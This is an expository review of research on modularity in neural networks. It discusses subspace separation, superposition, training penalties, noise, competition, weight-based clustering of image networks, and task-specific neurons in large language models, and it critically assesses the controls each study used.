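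Several other kinds of image network gave similar results. The main exception was the ResNet family, where even linear maps barely separated content from style. When Saha and colleagues shuffled the content and style labels in Swin-Base, the ratios fell to about 1. The method also did not separate a handwritten digit's exact shape from its category, which is the correct result because the shape determines the category.

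The experiments on language models tested whether a sentence's meaning could be separated from its grammatical structure. One subspace had to bring together paraphrases, and the other had to bring together sentences with the same structure but different words. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, dividing the neurons gave no separation. On a scale where 0 means that both subspaces find the right match equally often and 1 means that only the intended one does, linear maps scored 0.95 for structure and 0.79 for meaning. Rotation scored 0.85 and 0.48. Paraphrases often share words, so the subspace for meaning may partly reflect vocabulary. This is less of a concern for structure, because sentences with the same structure rarely had the same words in the same places.

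The paper's abstract describes these results as dissociations under ablation, but the tests on images and text measured only which examples were close together. These tests show that a linear map can separate the networks' representations of the two properties, not that the networks use separate parts to process them. Saha and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by removing the content subspace and checking whether the network can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures.

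The linear results also depend on how much the map may distort the activity. In the image experiments, some maps had condition numbers around 10,000. In a two-neuron network, such a map could separate two directions that are only about a hundredth of a degree apart, and a little noise would make them hard to distinguish. Saha and colleagues found good separation across a wide range of condition numbers, so the result does not depend on extreme maps. The rotation scores avoid the problem because rotations do not stretch the activity.

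### Separate subspaces are not superposition

Both separate subspaces and superposition can make a neuron respond to several things, but they have different causes. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel, that the network represents as a direction in its activity.

Suppose two neurons represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. Activating one feature by 1 unit changes a simple readout of each of the others by −0.5, because the directions are not perpendicular. The network can tolerate this if the features rarely occur together. But no reversible linear map can give all three features their own coordinates, since two neurons provide only two. If the neurons instead hold $x+y$ and $x-y$, such a map can give $x$ and $y$ their own coordinates, because there are only two variables.

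A network can have both modularity and superposition. Two tasks might use separate subspaces, each of which represents more features than it has dimensions. Ablating one subspace would then harm only one task, even though the features within it would be difficult to separate. A network might also have superposition without any division between tasks, so finding neurons that respond to many features is not enough to tell whether the network is modular.

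Tasks can also interfere when they use separate subspaces. *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection* (Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which all tasks use the same neurons but each has its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. In one example, the first task produces a repeating cycle of activity and the second can settle into either of two stable states. Each task works alone, but when both are present and the first has stronger connections, the cycle continues while the second task's activity fades to zero.

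Strong activity in one subspace pushes the shared neurons towards the flat part of their response curve, where they respond less to further input. This weakens the second task's signals even though its directions barely overlap with those of the first. Adding neurons makes the subspaces more nearly perpendicular but does not remove this effect. However, small changes to the connection strengths can select which task runs. Marschall and colleagues set the connection strengths by formula instead of training the network, and simplified the tasks, so it is unclear how strong the effect is in trained networks. Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks performed one task at a time, so their dissociation scores would not detect this interference.

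## Training with penalties, noise or competition added

Ordinary training on a separable task often doesn't separate a network's neurons into modules. Researchers have therefore tried adding penalties on weights or long connections, noise in the neurons, or competition between groups of neurons. Each has produced modules of some kind in networks trained by gradient descent.

That does not show that the modules come from the task. In simulated evolution, a penalty on connections raised the Q score even on a version of the retina task that could not be split. To test whether a penalty does the same under gradient descent, an experimenter would have to train networks with it on a task with separable parts and on one without them.

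### Penalties on weights

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained one network on five arithmetic rules. The network received two numbers, $a$ and $b$, as seven binary digits each, and had to output the last seven binary digits of $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. The rules shared three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons, but each had its own seven outputs.

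Training included an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Shrinking a weight by a given amount lowers this penalty equally whether the weight is large or small, so weights that do little to reduce the error go to zero. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Shrinking an already small weight barely lowers it, so many small weights survive. A connection that carries irrelevant information to a rule should therefore disappear under L1 but may persist under L2.

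To find the weights each rule depended on, Shi and colleagues switched off each of the network's 194,700 weights in turn and measured how much each rule's outputs changed. For each rule, they kept the quarter of each layer's weights that had the largest effects, except any with practically no effect, and set the others to zero. Each resulting subnetwork largely preserved performance on its own rule and did worse on the other rules.

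Without a penalty, these subnetworks were large and lost some accuracy on their own rules. A weak L1 penalty improved their accuracy, and a stronger one also made them much smaller. An L2 penalty of the same strength left them larger, less accurate and less specialised than the L1 penalty did.

The measure of specialisation starts with $p_{rq}$, the share of weight $q$'s importance that belongs to rule $r$. With five rules, the score for one weight is

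$$z_q=\frac{\sum_r p_{rq}^2-\frac15}{1-\frac15},$$

and a layer's score, $M$, is the average of $z_q$ with more important weights counting for more. A weight that matters to only one rule scores 1, one that matters equally to two rules scores 0.375, and one that matters equally to all five scores 0.

With no penalty, the median $M$ in the three blocks of weights leading into the hidden layers was 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277, in order from the input. A strong penalty raised the deepest block's median to 0.883, roughly the score of a weight with 95 per cent of its importance on one rule and the rest on another. Most of this specialisation developed gradually, since the block's median was 0.516 a fifth of the way through training. The first block remained much less specialised. All five rules use the same 14 input digits, so sharing the early processing may be useful.

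Shi and colleagues also combined the subnetworks in a new way. They fed the addition subnetwork's output and $a$ into the multiplication subnetwork, which computed $a(a+b)$ without further training. With the stronger penalties, this was at least as accurate as the full network's own answer. It also worked without a penalty, although the subnetworks were larger.

The separation was only partial. Accuracy here means the share of binary digits that are correct, and guessing gets at least half right. In a related experiment, one rule counted five times as much as the others during training. When that rule was $ab$ or $a(a+b)$, each subnetwork's accuracy, relative to the full network's, was about 0.16 to 0.19 higher on its own rule than on the others. The difference was much smaller when that rule was $a^2$ or $b^2$.

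Shi and colleagues did not run a control without separable parts. They repeated the experiment with logical rules and with arithmetic on pictures of digits, but both versions again had five rules with separate outputs. The missing control matters because sparseness alone could raise $M$ near the outputs. If the penalty leaves a neuron in the last hidden layer with only one outgoing connection, every weight leading into that neuron affects a single rule, whether or not the rules are separable. A simple check is to divide the 35 outputs into five arbitrary groups and calculate $M$ again. If $M$ were just as high, the weights would be specialised for individual digits, not rules.

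*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports roughly this kind of control for structural modularity. When networks were trained on random labels they could not learn, pruning made their weights more clustered, but no more clustered than the weights in shuffled versions of the same networks.

### Noise that grows with activity

A neuron that fires more strongly tends to vary more from one occasion to the next. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Daoyuan Qian, Qiyao Liang and Ila Fiete tested whether noise of this kind leads to modules. Their main task had four inputs and four outputs, each output a different random function of just one input. The network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons each.

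During training, they added random noise to every hidden neuron, with a variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$, where $h$ is the neuron's activity. If $\alpha$ is 0, the variance is the same at every level of activity. If $\alpha$ is 1, the variance grows in proportion to activity, as in a Poisson process, a standard model of random events such as nerve impulses. If $\alpha$ is 2, the standard deviation of the noise grows in proportion to activity.

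Networks trained without noise, or with $\alpha=0$, mixed the four inputs. With $\alpha=1$ or $\alpha=2$, they developed four separate pathways. More noise produced clearer modules but larger errors.

The reason lies in how noise reaches the output. With one hidden layer, the average squared error that the noise adds is

$$\Delta L=\sigma^2\sum_{j,k}w_{kj}^2\,|h_j|^\alpha,$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $w_{kj}$ is the weight from hidden neuron $j$ to output $k$. A noisy neuron does more damage when its outgoing weights are large. For $\alpha=0$, the activity drops out and the formula becomes an ordinary L2 penalty.

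A small linear example shows why $\alpha$ matters. Suppose a network's outputs must reproduce two inputs, $x$ and $y$. One network has a hidden neuron for each input, and another has hidden neurons that carry $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt2$. In units of $\sigma^2$, both networks have the same added error when $\alpha=0$, where it is 2, and when $\alpha=2$, where it is $x^2+y^2$. When $\alpha=1$, the added error is $|x|+|y|$ with separate neurons and $(|x+y|+|x-y|)/\sqrt2$ with mixed ones. For $x=1$ and $y=0$, these are 1 and 1.41.

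This agrees with the results for linear networks, which did not become modular with $\alpha=2$ but did with $\alpha=1$ when only one input was active at a time. Dorrell and colleagues' energy theory can favour mixing for such data, but it penalises squared activity and does not allow negative activity. With nonlinear neurons, the effect of the noise is harder to work out exactly, so the evidence comes mainly from experiments.

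Qian, Liang and Fiete then removed the noise and used the formula itself as a penalty, adding it up over all layers. This also produced modules. Because they tested several alternatives on the same four-function task, their results allow a direct comparison:

| Added to training | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or noise independent of activity | Mixed pathways |
| Noise that grows with activity | Four modules |
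| Penalty on squared weights times activity | Four modules |
| The same penalty, with tanh or sigmoid neurons | Less modular |
| Penalty on activity alone | Modules, but some neurons stopped responding |
| L2 penalty on weights | Mixed pathways |
| L1 penalty on weights | Very sparse, with no reliable count of modules |
| Dropout | Modules |

Dropout, a common training technique, switches off each neuron at random, here with a 5 per cent chance. This acts like noise that grows with activity, because switching off a very active neuron has a larger effect than switching off a quiet one. Some standard training methods may therefore already favour modules, at least on tasks this simple.

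Two further tasks come closest to a control. In one, the network had to mix two of the four inputs before applying the functions, and in the other it had to apply the functions first and then mix two of the results. When the mixing came first, the first layer had three modules and later layers had four. When the mixing came last, the network had four modules until the final layer, where two of them merged. The penalty was the same in both tasks, so the different divisions are good evidence that the modules followed the task. But both tasks still had separable parts, and no test used outputs that depended inseparably on all the inputs.

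The penalty also needs many examples to work. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, the network needs examples that show the effect of changing that input slightly, so the examples must be close together in every dimension. Qian, Liang and Fiete estimate that the number of examples needed grows roughly as $Dm^D$, where $D$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the number of examples needed for one input. If $m$ is 10, that is about 40,000 examples for four inputs and 500,000 for five. Their experiments also showed exponential growth.

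With enough examples, networks trained with the penalty resisted noise better than those trained with L2. The researchers divided other networks into modules by hand, and these generalised far beyond their training data. In one test, networks were trained on a bell-shaped function of two inputs, using only examples in which both inputs had the same sign, and had to predict the output when the signs differed. The network with a separate module for each input usually did this almost perfectly, while two networks without that division did not. But two or three of every 20 modular networks learned a different function that fitted the training examples and failed on the new ones. The researchers did not test whether modules produced by the penalty would generalise as well.

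### Charging for long connections

Neurons in an ordinary artificial network have no positions. In brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced, each neuron has a place in space and long connections cost more than short ones. The quantity to minimise is

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_i d_i\,|w_i|,$$

where $d_i$ is the length of connection $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (A similar term penalises the thresholds.) The method also swaps neurons within a layer whenever this shortens the wiring. A swap moves the connections along with the neurons, so it does not change what the network computes. Neurons that exchange a lot of information should end up close together, while unrelated functions have no reason to pay for connections between them.

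Liu, Gan and Tegmark used an L1 penalty weighted by the distance between connected neurons to train a network to compute $x_2^2+\sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1+x_3)^3$, which have no inputs in common. The network separated into two parallel parts, with a small increase in error. An L1 penalty without the distance weighting made the network sparse but did not separate it. In another task, the outputs were $x_1^2$, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2$, and they shared a layer with only three active neurons, one for each square.

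A third task produced modules that did not correspond to subtasks. The network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Its connections formed three separate groups, but removing any one group cut accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. Liu and colleagues describe the groups as voters that together produce the correct answer. They did not intend this task as a control, but the result shows that training with a distance penalty can produce structural modules even when a task has no obvious subtasks.

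Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, applied the method to recurrent networks trained on the 20 cognitive tasks that Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues had used. The 400 hidden neurons were arranged on a 20-by-20 grid, and only about 100 of them were still important after training. The researchers grouped these neurons by the tasks in which their activity varied. Neurons in the same group were closer together than in 10,000 versions with shuffled positions. Networks trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty did not differ from their shuffled versions. A harder set of 84 tasks gave similar results.

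This experiment shows that the distance penalty can bring related neurons together in space, but not that it creates the division of functions. Without the penalty, a neuron's position has no effect on training, so there is no reason for similar neurons to be neighbours. Yang and colleagues had also found functional clusters in many networks trained without a distance penalty. Shuffling the positions doesn't test whether the task matters, and *Growing Brains* includes no control task without shared or separable parts.

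Distance penalties can raise Q without any help from the task. Suppose 100 neurons sit on a 10-by-10 grid and each is linked only to its nearest neighbours. Dividing the grid into four squares puts 160 of the 180 links inside modules, so Q is at least

$$\frac{160}{180}-4\left(\frac14\right)^2\approx0.64.$$

This network has a high Q simply because its links are short. Comparing it with random networks of the same density would not correct for this, because randomly placed links would not be short.

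Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, trained networks while penalising both distance and a measure of how easily signals can spread between neurons. Some networks had to remember a location and choose the option nearest to it, and others had to recognise spoken digits in English and German. Neither task consisted of several tasks with separate outputs, but in both cases modularity (Q) was higher than with an L1 penalty alone. They conclude that the constraints drove this structure, rather than the particular task. They did not include a task designed to be separable, so their results don't show how much a separable task would add.

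The strength of the penalty also matters. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), modularity kept rising with the strength of the penalty when longer connections were penalized more, but otherwise it peaked at a weaker setting. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that an increasing penalty on connections led networks trained by trial and error to develop separate modules for horizontal and vertical navigation, a natural division of the task. Beyond a certain point, however, a stronger penalty made performance collapse. A penalty this strong can also remove connections that the task requires.

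### Competition between groups of neurons

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) divided a layer into groups in advance and let training determine what each group would do. For each image, the network kept the group with the strongest activity and set the others to zero. Only the winning group then learned from the error on that image, so it became better suited to similar images and more likely to win on them again.

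One group could come to win every image. To prevent this, training minimised

$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\Big[\big\langle H(q(x))\big\rangle-H(\bar q)\Big].$$

$q(x)$ is each group's probability of winning image $x$, and $\bar q$ is its average over many images. The entropy $H$ is high when the probabilities are evenly spread and low when one group dominates. Minimising the expression therefore favours a clear winner for each image, but different winners across images. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of this objective relative to the task. Groups could also compete for neurons, since widening one group narrowed the others.

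The main experiment used photographs from 100 classes and four groups of neurons. Rossigneux and Haroun measured how much the winning group revealed about an image's class, on a scale from 0 to about 1.39, the maximum for four groups. They also removed each group and compared the loss of accuracy on the classes that most often activated it with the loss on all other classes. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks and networks with a penalty that forced the weights into clusters:

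| | Ordinary training | Forced clusters | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.8% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Information about class, middle layer | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Extra loss on a group's own classes, middle layer | 10.6 points | 21.9 points | 11.0 points |
| Extra loss on a group's own classes, last hidden layer | 6.8 points | 13.9 points | 18.2 points |

The ablation results come from one network of each kind, with competition in both layers. "Middle" refers to the second of the three fully connected hidden layers.

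Competition clearly made the winning group more informative. Similar classes, such as different kinds of dog, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. The ablation results are less clear. In the middle layer, competition gave almost the same result as ordinary training, where the groups were arbitrary blocks of neurons. Some difference is expected even with arbitrary groups, because each class is assigned to the group that responds to it most strongly. Competition produced a much larger difference than the other methods only in the last hidden layer.

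Rossigneux and Haroun argue that forcing weights into clusters damages accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles. Their results only partly support this. Forcing clusters lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, but so did adding competition. On CIFAR-100, another image dataset, the forced-cluster networks scored 49.0 per cent and ordinary ones 47.8 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs. Filan and colleagues also found that training directly for clustered weights reduced accuracy only slightly.

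The second half of the claim has better support, since which cluster was most active revealed almost nothing about an image's class. But the ablation results suggest that the clusters did have some specific functions. The classes were unevenly divided among them, with one cluster responsible for 69 of the 100 classes in the middle layer and 86 in the last hidden layer. Competition divided the classes much more evenly, with 23 to 28 per group.

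Competition in the first fully connected layer lowered accuracy from 58.8 to 57.2 per cent, while competition in either of the next two layers raised it slightly. As in the arithmetic networks, early processing seems more useful when shared. Groups could work alone only if they had competed throughout training. When all four stayed active during training, they still came to prefer different classes, but accuracy fell when only the winning group was left on at the end.

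Rossigneux and Haroun repeated the experiment with randomly chosen sets of classes, but these sets still contained classes with visible similarities. They did not run a control without class structure. The added terms reward a network for sending different images to different groups even if the division does not help classify them. Training on the same photographs with shuffled labels would show how much of the division comes from competition and the images alone rather than from the classification task.

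### Comparing the task with the added pressure

The sizes of these effects can't be compared across the studies because each measured something different: the importance of single weights, the number of separate pathways, the positions of neurons, or the information that a winning group carries. The mixing tasks in the noise experiments are the best evidence that the task shaped the modules. There is direct evidence that distance penalties can raise a modularity score even when the task wasn't designed to be separable.

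The four-function task could be used to compare the added pressures on the same series of tasks. An experimenter could keep the network and the number of examples the same, but make each output depend on one, two or all four inputs in a way that cannot be split into simpler parts. If the modules merged as the outputs came to depend on more inputs, the task would be determining them. If the network still divided into four when every output depended on every input, the added pressure would be the more likely cause.

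## Clusters in the weights of image networks

The task of naming the object in a photograph has no predefined subtasks. If a network trained on it has modules, they could correspond to kinds of object, to textures, or to nothing a person would recognise. Filan and colleagues therefore looked for groups of neurons using the weights alone, first in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) and then in a larger study in 2021.

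### From weights to clusters

The method starts by turning the network into a graph. In a fully connected network, each neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs, and the absolute value of the weight between two neurons is the strength of their link. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image, so each node is instead a channel, the set of outputs that one filter produces across the image. The strength of the link between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights that connect them.

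Spectral clustering then divides the nodes into groups, usually 12. If $A$ is the table of link strengths and $D$ has each node's total strength on its diagonal, the algorithm finds the 12 eigenvectors of

$$I-D^{-1}A$$

with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every neuron one number, so together they give it a position in 12 dimensions. Strongly connected neurons tend to have similar positions. In a network made of 12 disconnected pieces, all the neurons in a piece would have exactly the same position. A second algorithm, k-means, groups the neurons that lie close together.

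The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how much weight crosses between clusters, and a lower value means a more modular network. Filan and colleagues interpret it by picking a cluster at random and then one of its links, with stronger links more likely to be picked. The chance that this link leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by the number of clusters. With 12 clusters, an n-cut of 9 means a 75 per cent chance.

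Finally, the researchers call a trained network "relatively clusterable" if its n-cut is lower than those of all 50 of its shuffled versions. If shuffling made no difference, this would happen less than 2 per cent of the time.

### Results on ordinary images

The clearest results came from fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Before training, their n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4. After training on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the average was 10.02, and all five networks were relatively clusterable. Pruning 90 per cent of the connections during further training lowered the average to 8.88, compared with 9.18 for the shuffled versions. With both pruning and dropout, the average was 8.35, compared with 9.25 for the shuffled versions. Networks trained on pictures of clothing gave similar results.

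These differences are consistent but small. Even in the pruned networks trained with dropout, a link had about a 70 per cent chance of leading out of its cluster, compared with 77 per cent after shuffling.

Penalties on weights gave erratic results. With an L1 penalty and pruning, the average n-cut was 10.06, but the shuffled versions averaged 2.72, so training had made the arrangement much less clustered than chance. This seems to conflict with Shi and colleagues' finding that an L1 penalty made weights more specialised in arithmetic networks. But a low n-cut doesn't always indicate meaningful modules. Some networks trained with an L2 penalty had n-cuts near zero because a few small groups of neurons were almost disconnected from the rest, and Filan and colleagues retrained them until this no longer happened. Shuffling the uneven weights of an L1 network may create similar groups.

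Convolutional networks were mostly not relatively clusterable. A small one trained on digits without penalties or dropout had an average n-cut of 10.46 after pruning, higher than the 10.03 of its shuffled versions. Filan and colleagues tested 25 larger networks, of a kind called VGG, trained to classify the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. They tested each network before and after pruning, and the networks were relatively clusterable in only 10 of the 50 tests. Nine of those 10 were on pruned networks trained with dropout.

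The study also tested six large classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs. Five had lower n-cuts than all 100 of their shuffled versions, and the sixth had a lower n-cut than all but one. The reductions ranged from about 1 to 7 per cent. The study tested only one trained copy of each model, and all six designs date from 2016 or earlier.

### Training on random data

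Clusters might form because the data have structure, because the network learns something, or simply because gradient descent and pruning change the weights. To separate these explanations, Filan and colleagues trained the fully connected networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 such images, the networks couldn't learn the labels. With 3,000 images and longer training, those without dropout memorised every label. The table shows the results after pruning:

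| Training data | Dropout | Training accuracy | N-cut | Average n-cut when shuffled | Relatively clusterable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 100% | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 97% | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| 60,000 random images | No | 10% | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000 random images | Yes | 10% | 9.31 | 9.32 | 0 of 10 |
| 3,000 random images | No | 100% | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |
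| 3,000 random images | Yes | 21% | 8.82 | 8.98 | 6 of 10 |

The networks that learned nothing were no more clustered than their shuffled versions, even when trained for 50 times as long. Gradient descent and pruning therefore do not produce relative clusterability unless the network also fits its data.

Some networks memorised images whose labels followed no rule, so there were no shared subtasks to find. These networks were still at least as clustered as those trained on digits without dropout. A low n-cut is therefore not evidence that a network has picked up separable structure in its data.

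The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of such structure. The memorising networks were trained on a twentieth as many images, in a fixed order and for five times as many passes, so their n-cuts are not directly comparable with those of the digit networks. Two networks with the same n-cut can also have clusters that do very different things. Training on real images with random labels would be a useful further comparison, because it would keep the structure of the images but remove its connection with the labels.

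### Images built from separate parts

Filan and colleagues came closer to varying separability itself with the side-by-side digits. They compared networks that had to add two independent digits with networks that had to name a single digit shown on both sides, and so could rely on either half. After pruning, the average n-cut was 0.72 below that of the shuffled networks for the sums and 0.11 below for the matching digits. With pictures of clothing, the gaps were 0.41 for the sums and 0.35 for the matching pictures, and the networks trained on sums had the higher absolute n-cut.

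The larger gap for sums is consistent with separable tasks producing modules. However, the sums were also harder (92 per cent accuracy on new digit images, against about 99 per cent for the other task), and difficulty might affect clustering. When small convolutional networks received the two images as separate input channels, none of the pruned ones was relatively clusterable after training on either task.

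Two other datasets gave conflicting results. In one, a network received two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and had to calculate 512 polynomials, each a sum of terms from the same set of nine, such as $x^2y$. The pruned networks had an average n-cut of 8.01, compared with 9.30 when shuffled, a larger gap than for digits or clothing. The other dataset mixed handwritten digits with pictures of vertical lines, which the network had to count. The n-cut was 7.96 for the mixture, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. It should have been lower for the mixture than for either kind alone if different regions of the network specialised in different kinds of picture.

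Filan's doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), includes these experiments. Filan calls the comparison of datasets ambiguous and says that no simple theory predicts the results.

### Whether the clusters do specialised work

Hod and colleagues, a team that included most of the same researchers, tested what the clusters do. They divided each cluster by layer and compared every piece with matching random groups of neurons. They tested both clusters based on weights and clusters of neurons whose activity rose and fell together.

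The first test was ablation. For each piece $i$, the researchers calculated $p_i$, its rank among the random groups as a fraction, which is low if removing the piece did unusually great harm. They then combined the ranks of all $n$ pieces:

$$F=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i.$$

Chance gives an $F$ of about 0.98. A few exceptionally important pieces can raise $F$ even when most are ordinary, so Hod and colleagues also calculated the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the accuracy lost by removing a piece and $\mu$ is the average loss for the random groups. A value of 1 means no difference. For clusters based on weights across the whole network, the results were:

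| Network and data | $F$ | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

Every network had more highly important pieces than expected by chance, but in three of the five, the typical piece mattered less than a random group. An average effect of 0.68 corresponds to about half the accuracy loss of a random group, and 1.21 to about one and a half times that loss.

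A cluster can be important without being specialised. If a cluster handled particular kinds of object, removing it should harm performance on some classes much more than on others. Hod and colleagues found almost no evidence of this. In VGG-16, removing a cluster affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group of neurons did.

They also generated images that activated each group of neurons as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly activate a whole group, the neurons in that group probably respond to related features. In VGG-16, clusters based on weights responded about 9 to 16 per cent more strongly to their images than random groups did to theirs. In the CIFAR-10 networks, clusters based on activity responded about twice as strongly as random groups, but this comparison is less informative because the method had chosen those neurons for being active together. In the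 same networks, clusters based on weights responded only slightly more strongly than random groups, or less strongly.

Some clusters could be sets of near-duplicate neurons, which would have similar weights and respond to the same images. To check this, Hod and colleagues trained VGG networks without dropout or an L2 penalty, both of which encourage duplication. The average effect of ablation rose for all four clustering methods, from a range of 0.68–0.96 to 0.99–1.05. This suggests that duplication does not explain the ablation results. The check is less useful for the test with generated images, because the paper prints the same figures for these networks in both tests, apparently by mistake.

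Clusters matched parts of the data more directly when the images contained side-by-side digits. In the first layer of networks trained on sums, almost all the clusters responded mainly to one half of the image, and did so more than random groups. This is good evidence that clusters can follow a division in the input, but it doesn't show that later layers kept the digits separate. Hod and colleagues also did not test whether removing a cluster harmed recognition of only one digit. The result may also depend on each digit having its own input pixels, as with the two additions that Csordás and colleagues' networks learned separately.

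### Disagreements about measures and chance

The result depends on the number of clusters. Nearly all the pruned fully connected networks were still relatively clusterable with 4, 7 or 10 clusters instead of 12, but none of the 40 networks was with two clusters.

The layers probably explain this. If all the weights were equally strong on average, cutting the network between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of about 0.34. The trained networks and their shuffled versions both averaged between 0.31 and 0.33, so the algorithm seems to have separated early layers from late ones. Shuffling weights within a layer does not change the total weight between layers, so this test would miss two modules running side by side. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* describes a related problem with the Louvain algorithm, a common way to search for the division with the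 highest Q score. In layered networks, Louvain found groups that spanned too few layers and did not follow the direction of processing.

The n-cut can also change without any change in the network's behaviour. In a ReLU network, multiplying all of a hidden neuron's incoming weights and its threshold by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, leaves every output the same. But this changes the link strengths in the graph, and can change the clusters. Filan and colleagues corrected for this when they trained networks to have a low n-cut, because otherwise training could have lowered the n-cut without making the network more modular.

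Shuffling also has a weakness, because it preserves a layer's weights but not each neuron's total weight. If training makes some neurons much more strongly connected than others, shuffling evens out the difference, and the trained network may differ from its shuffled versions for that reason alone. Filan and colleagues partly addressed this by shuffling only the non-zero weights of some pruned networks, which preserves the number of connections at each neuron. The trained networks still had lower n-cuts than the shuffled ones, so the pattern of connections left by pruning did not fully explain their clusters.

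Later work uses stricter comparisons. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) groups attention heads, components of the networks behind most language models, by how their activity varies together. It compares the results with several kinds of randomised data, including graphs rewired so that every node keeps its number of links.

According to a second-hand account of unpublished work, Filan said that the team repeated its experiments with a different measure of modularity and found no more than chance would produce. The account doesn't name the measure or give any figures, so the result is hard to weigh against the published ones. But such a reversal is plausible, because other researchers noticed that a measure based on the size of weights and one based on how strongly neurons affect one another seemed to give very different answers, so one might find significant modularity in a network where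 the other found none.

*Clustering Units in Neural Networks* calls defining and measuring modularity an open problem. It compares two ways to judge whether neurons have similar functions: by how they respond to changes in the input, or by how changes in their activity affect the output. Clustering neurons by their weights does not directly measure either their responses or their effects.

### How the claim stands now

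The early papers still support the limited claim that training often makes weights slightly more clustered than chance would. They don't show that image networks consist of nearly separate parts, and later studies have found the opposite. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) describes pretrained models as "highly unclusterable". *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) also used spectral clustering and found that the clusters in pretrained models were highly enmeshed.

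These findings conflict less with the earlier ones than the wording suggests. A network can be more clustered than its shuffled versions even when most of its weight is on connections between clusters, as in Filan and colleagues' fully connected networks. Comparing a network with its shuffled versions shows whether training affected how the weights are arranged, but the amount of interaction between clusters matters more to someone who hopes to study one cluster at a time.

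Lower interaction may not lead to specialisation either. A later abstract by Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues reports that networks trained to have separate clusters were no more specialised by task, though they formed smaller circuits.

In the 2024 thesis, Filan maintains that the clusters have some functional role but says it is still unclear what that role is. Filan also questions whether neurons are the right nodes for the graph, and suggests using directions in a layer's activity instead. Saha and colleagues have since examined whether a rotation or another reversible transformation of the activity can reveal modular structure that is not visible in the neurons. A graph with one node per neuron could miss such structure even with a perfect clustering algorithm and a suitable comparison with chance.

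## Specialised neurons in large language models

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. This involves many kinds of problem, since some sentences may take only grammar to finish, while others take arithmetic or a guess about what someone feels. If separable problems lead to modules, the model might develop different neurons for different kinds of problem.

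The most detailed evidence that this happens comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in four domains: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and computer code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Each domain corresponds to a network of regions in the human brain, although neuroscientists have not tested many of the tasks on people.

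### Finding the neurons for a task

Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers. One pair is "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". In a social task, changing "won" to "lost" in a sentence about a competition changes the correct answer from "joyful" to "sad". Han and colleagues used only pairs where the model answered both prompts correctly.

They looked at the hidden neurons in the models' feed-forward layers, of which each model has between 1.3 and 2.5 million. To estimate how much each neuron contributes to choosing the right answer, they used a method called attribution patching. They ran the model on the original prompt and recorded every neuron's activity just before the answer, then did the same for the alternative prompt. Next, they calculated how much a small rise in each neuron's activity would change $m$, the strength of the model's preference for the original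 answer over the alternative one. The score of neuron $i$ is

$$a_i=\big(z_i^{\text{orig}}-z_i^{\text{alt}}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $z_i^{\text{alt}}$ are its activities on the two prompts. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the alternative, and each unit of activity adds 0.2 to $m$. Its score is 0.4, which means that giving the neuron its alternative activity should lower $m$ by about 0.4. This is only an estimate, because the effect of each unit may change along the way. But one calculation covers every neuron, whereas replacing them one at a time would take more than a million runs.

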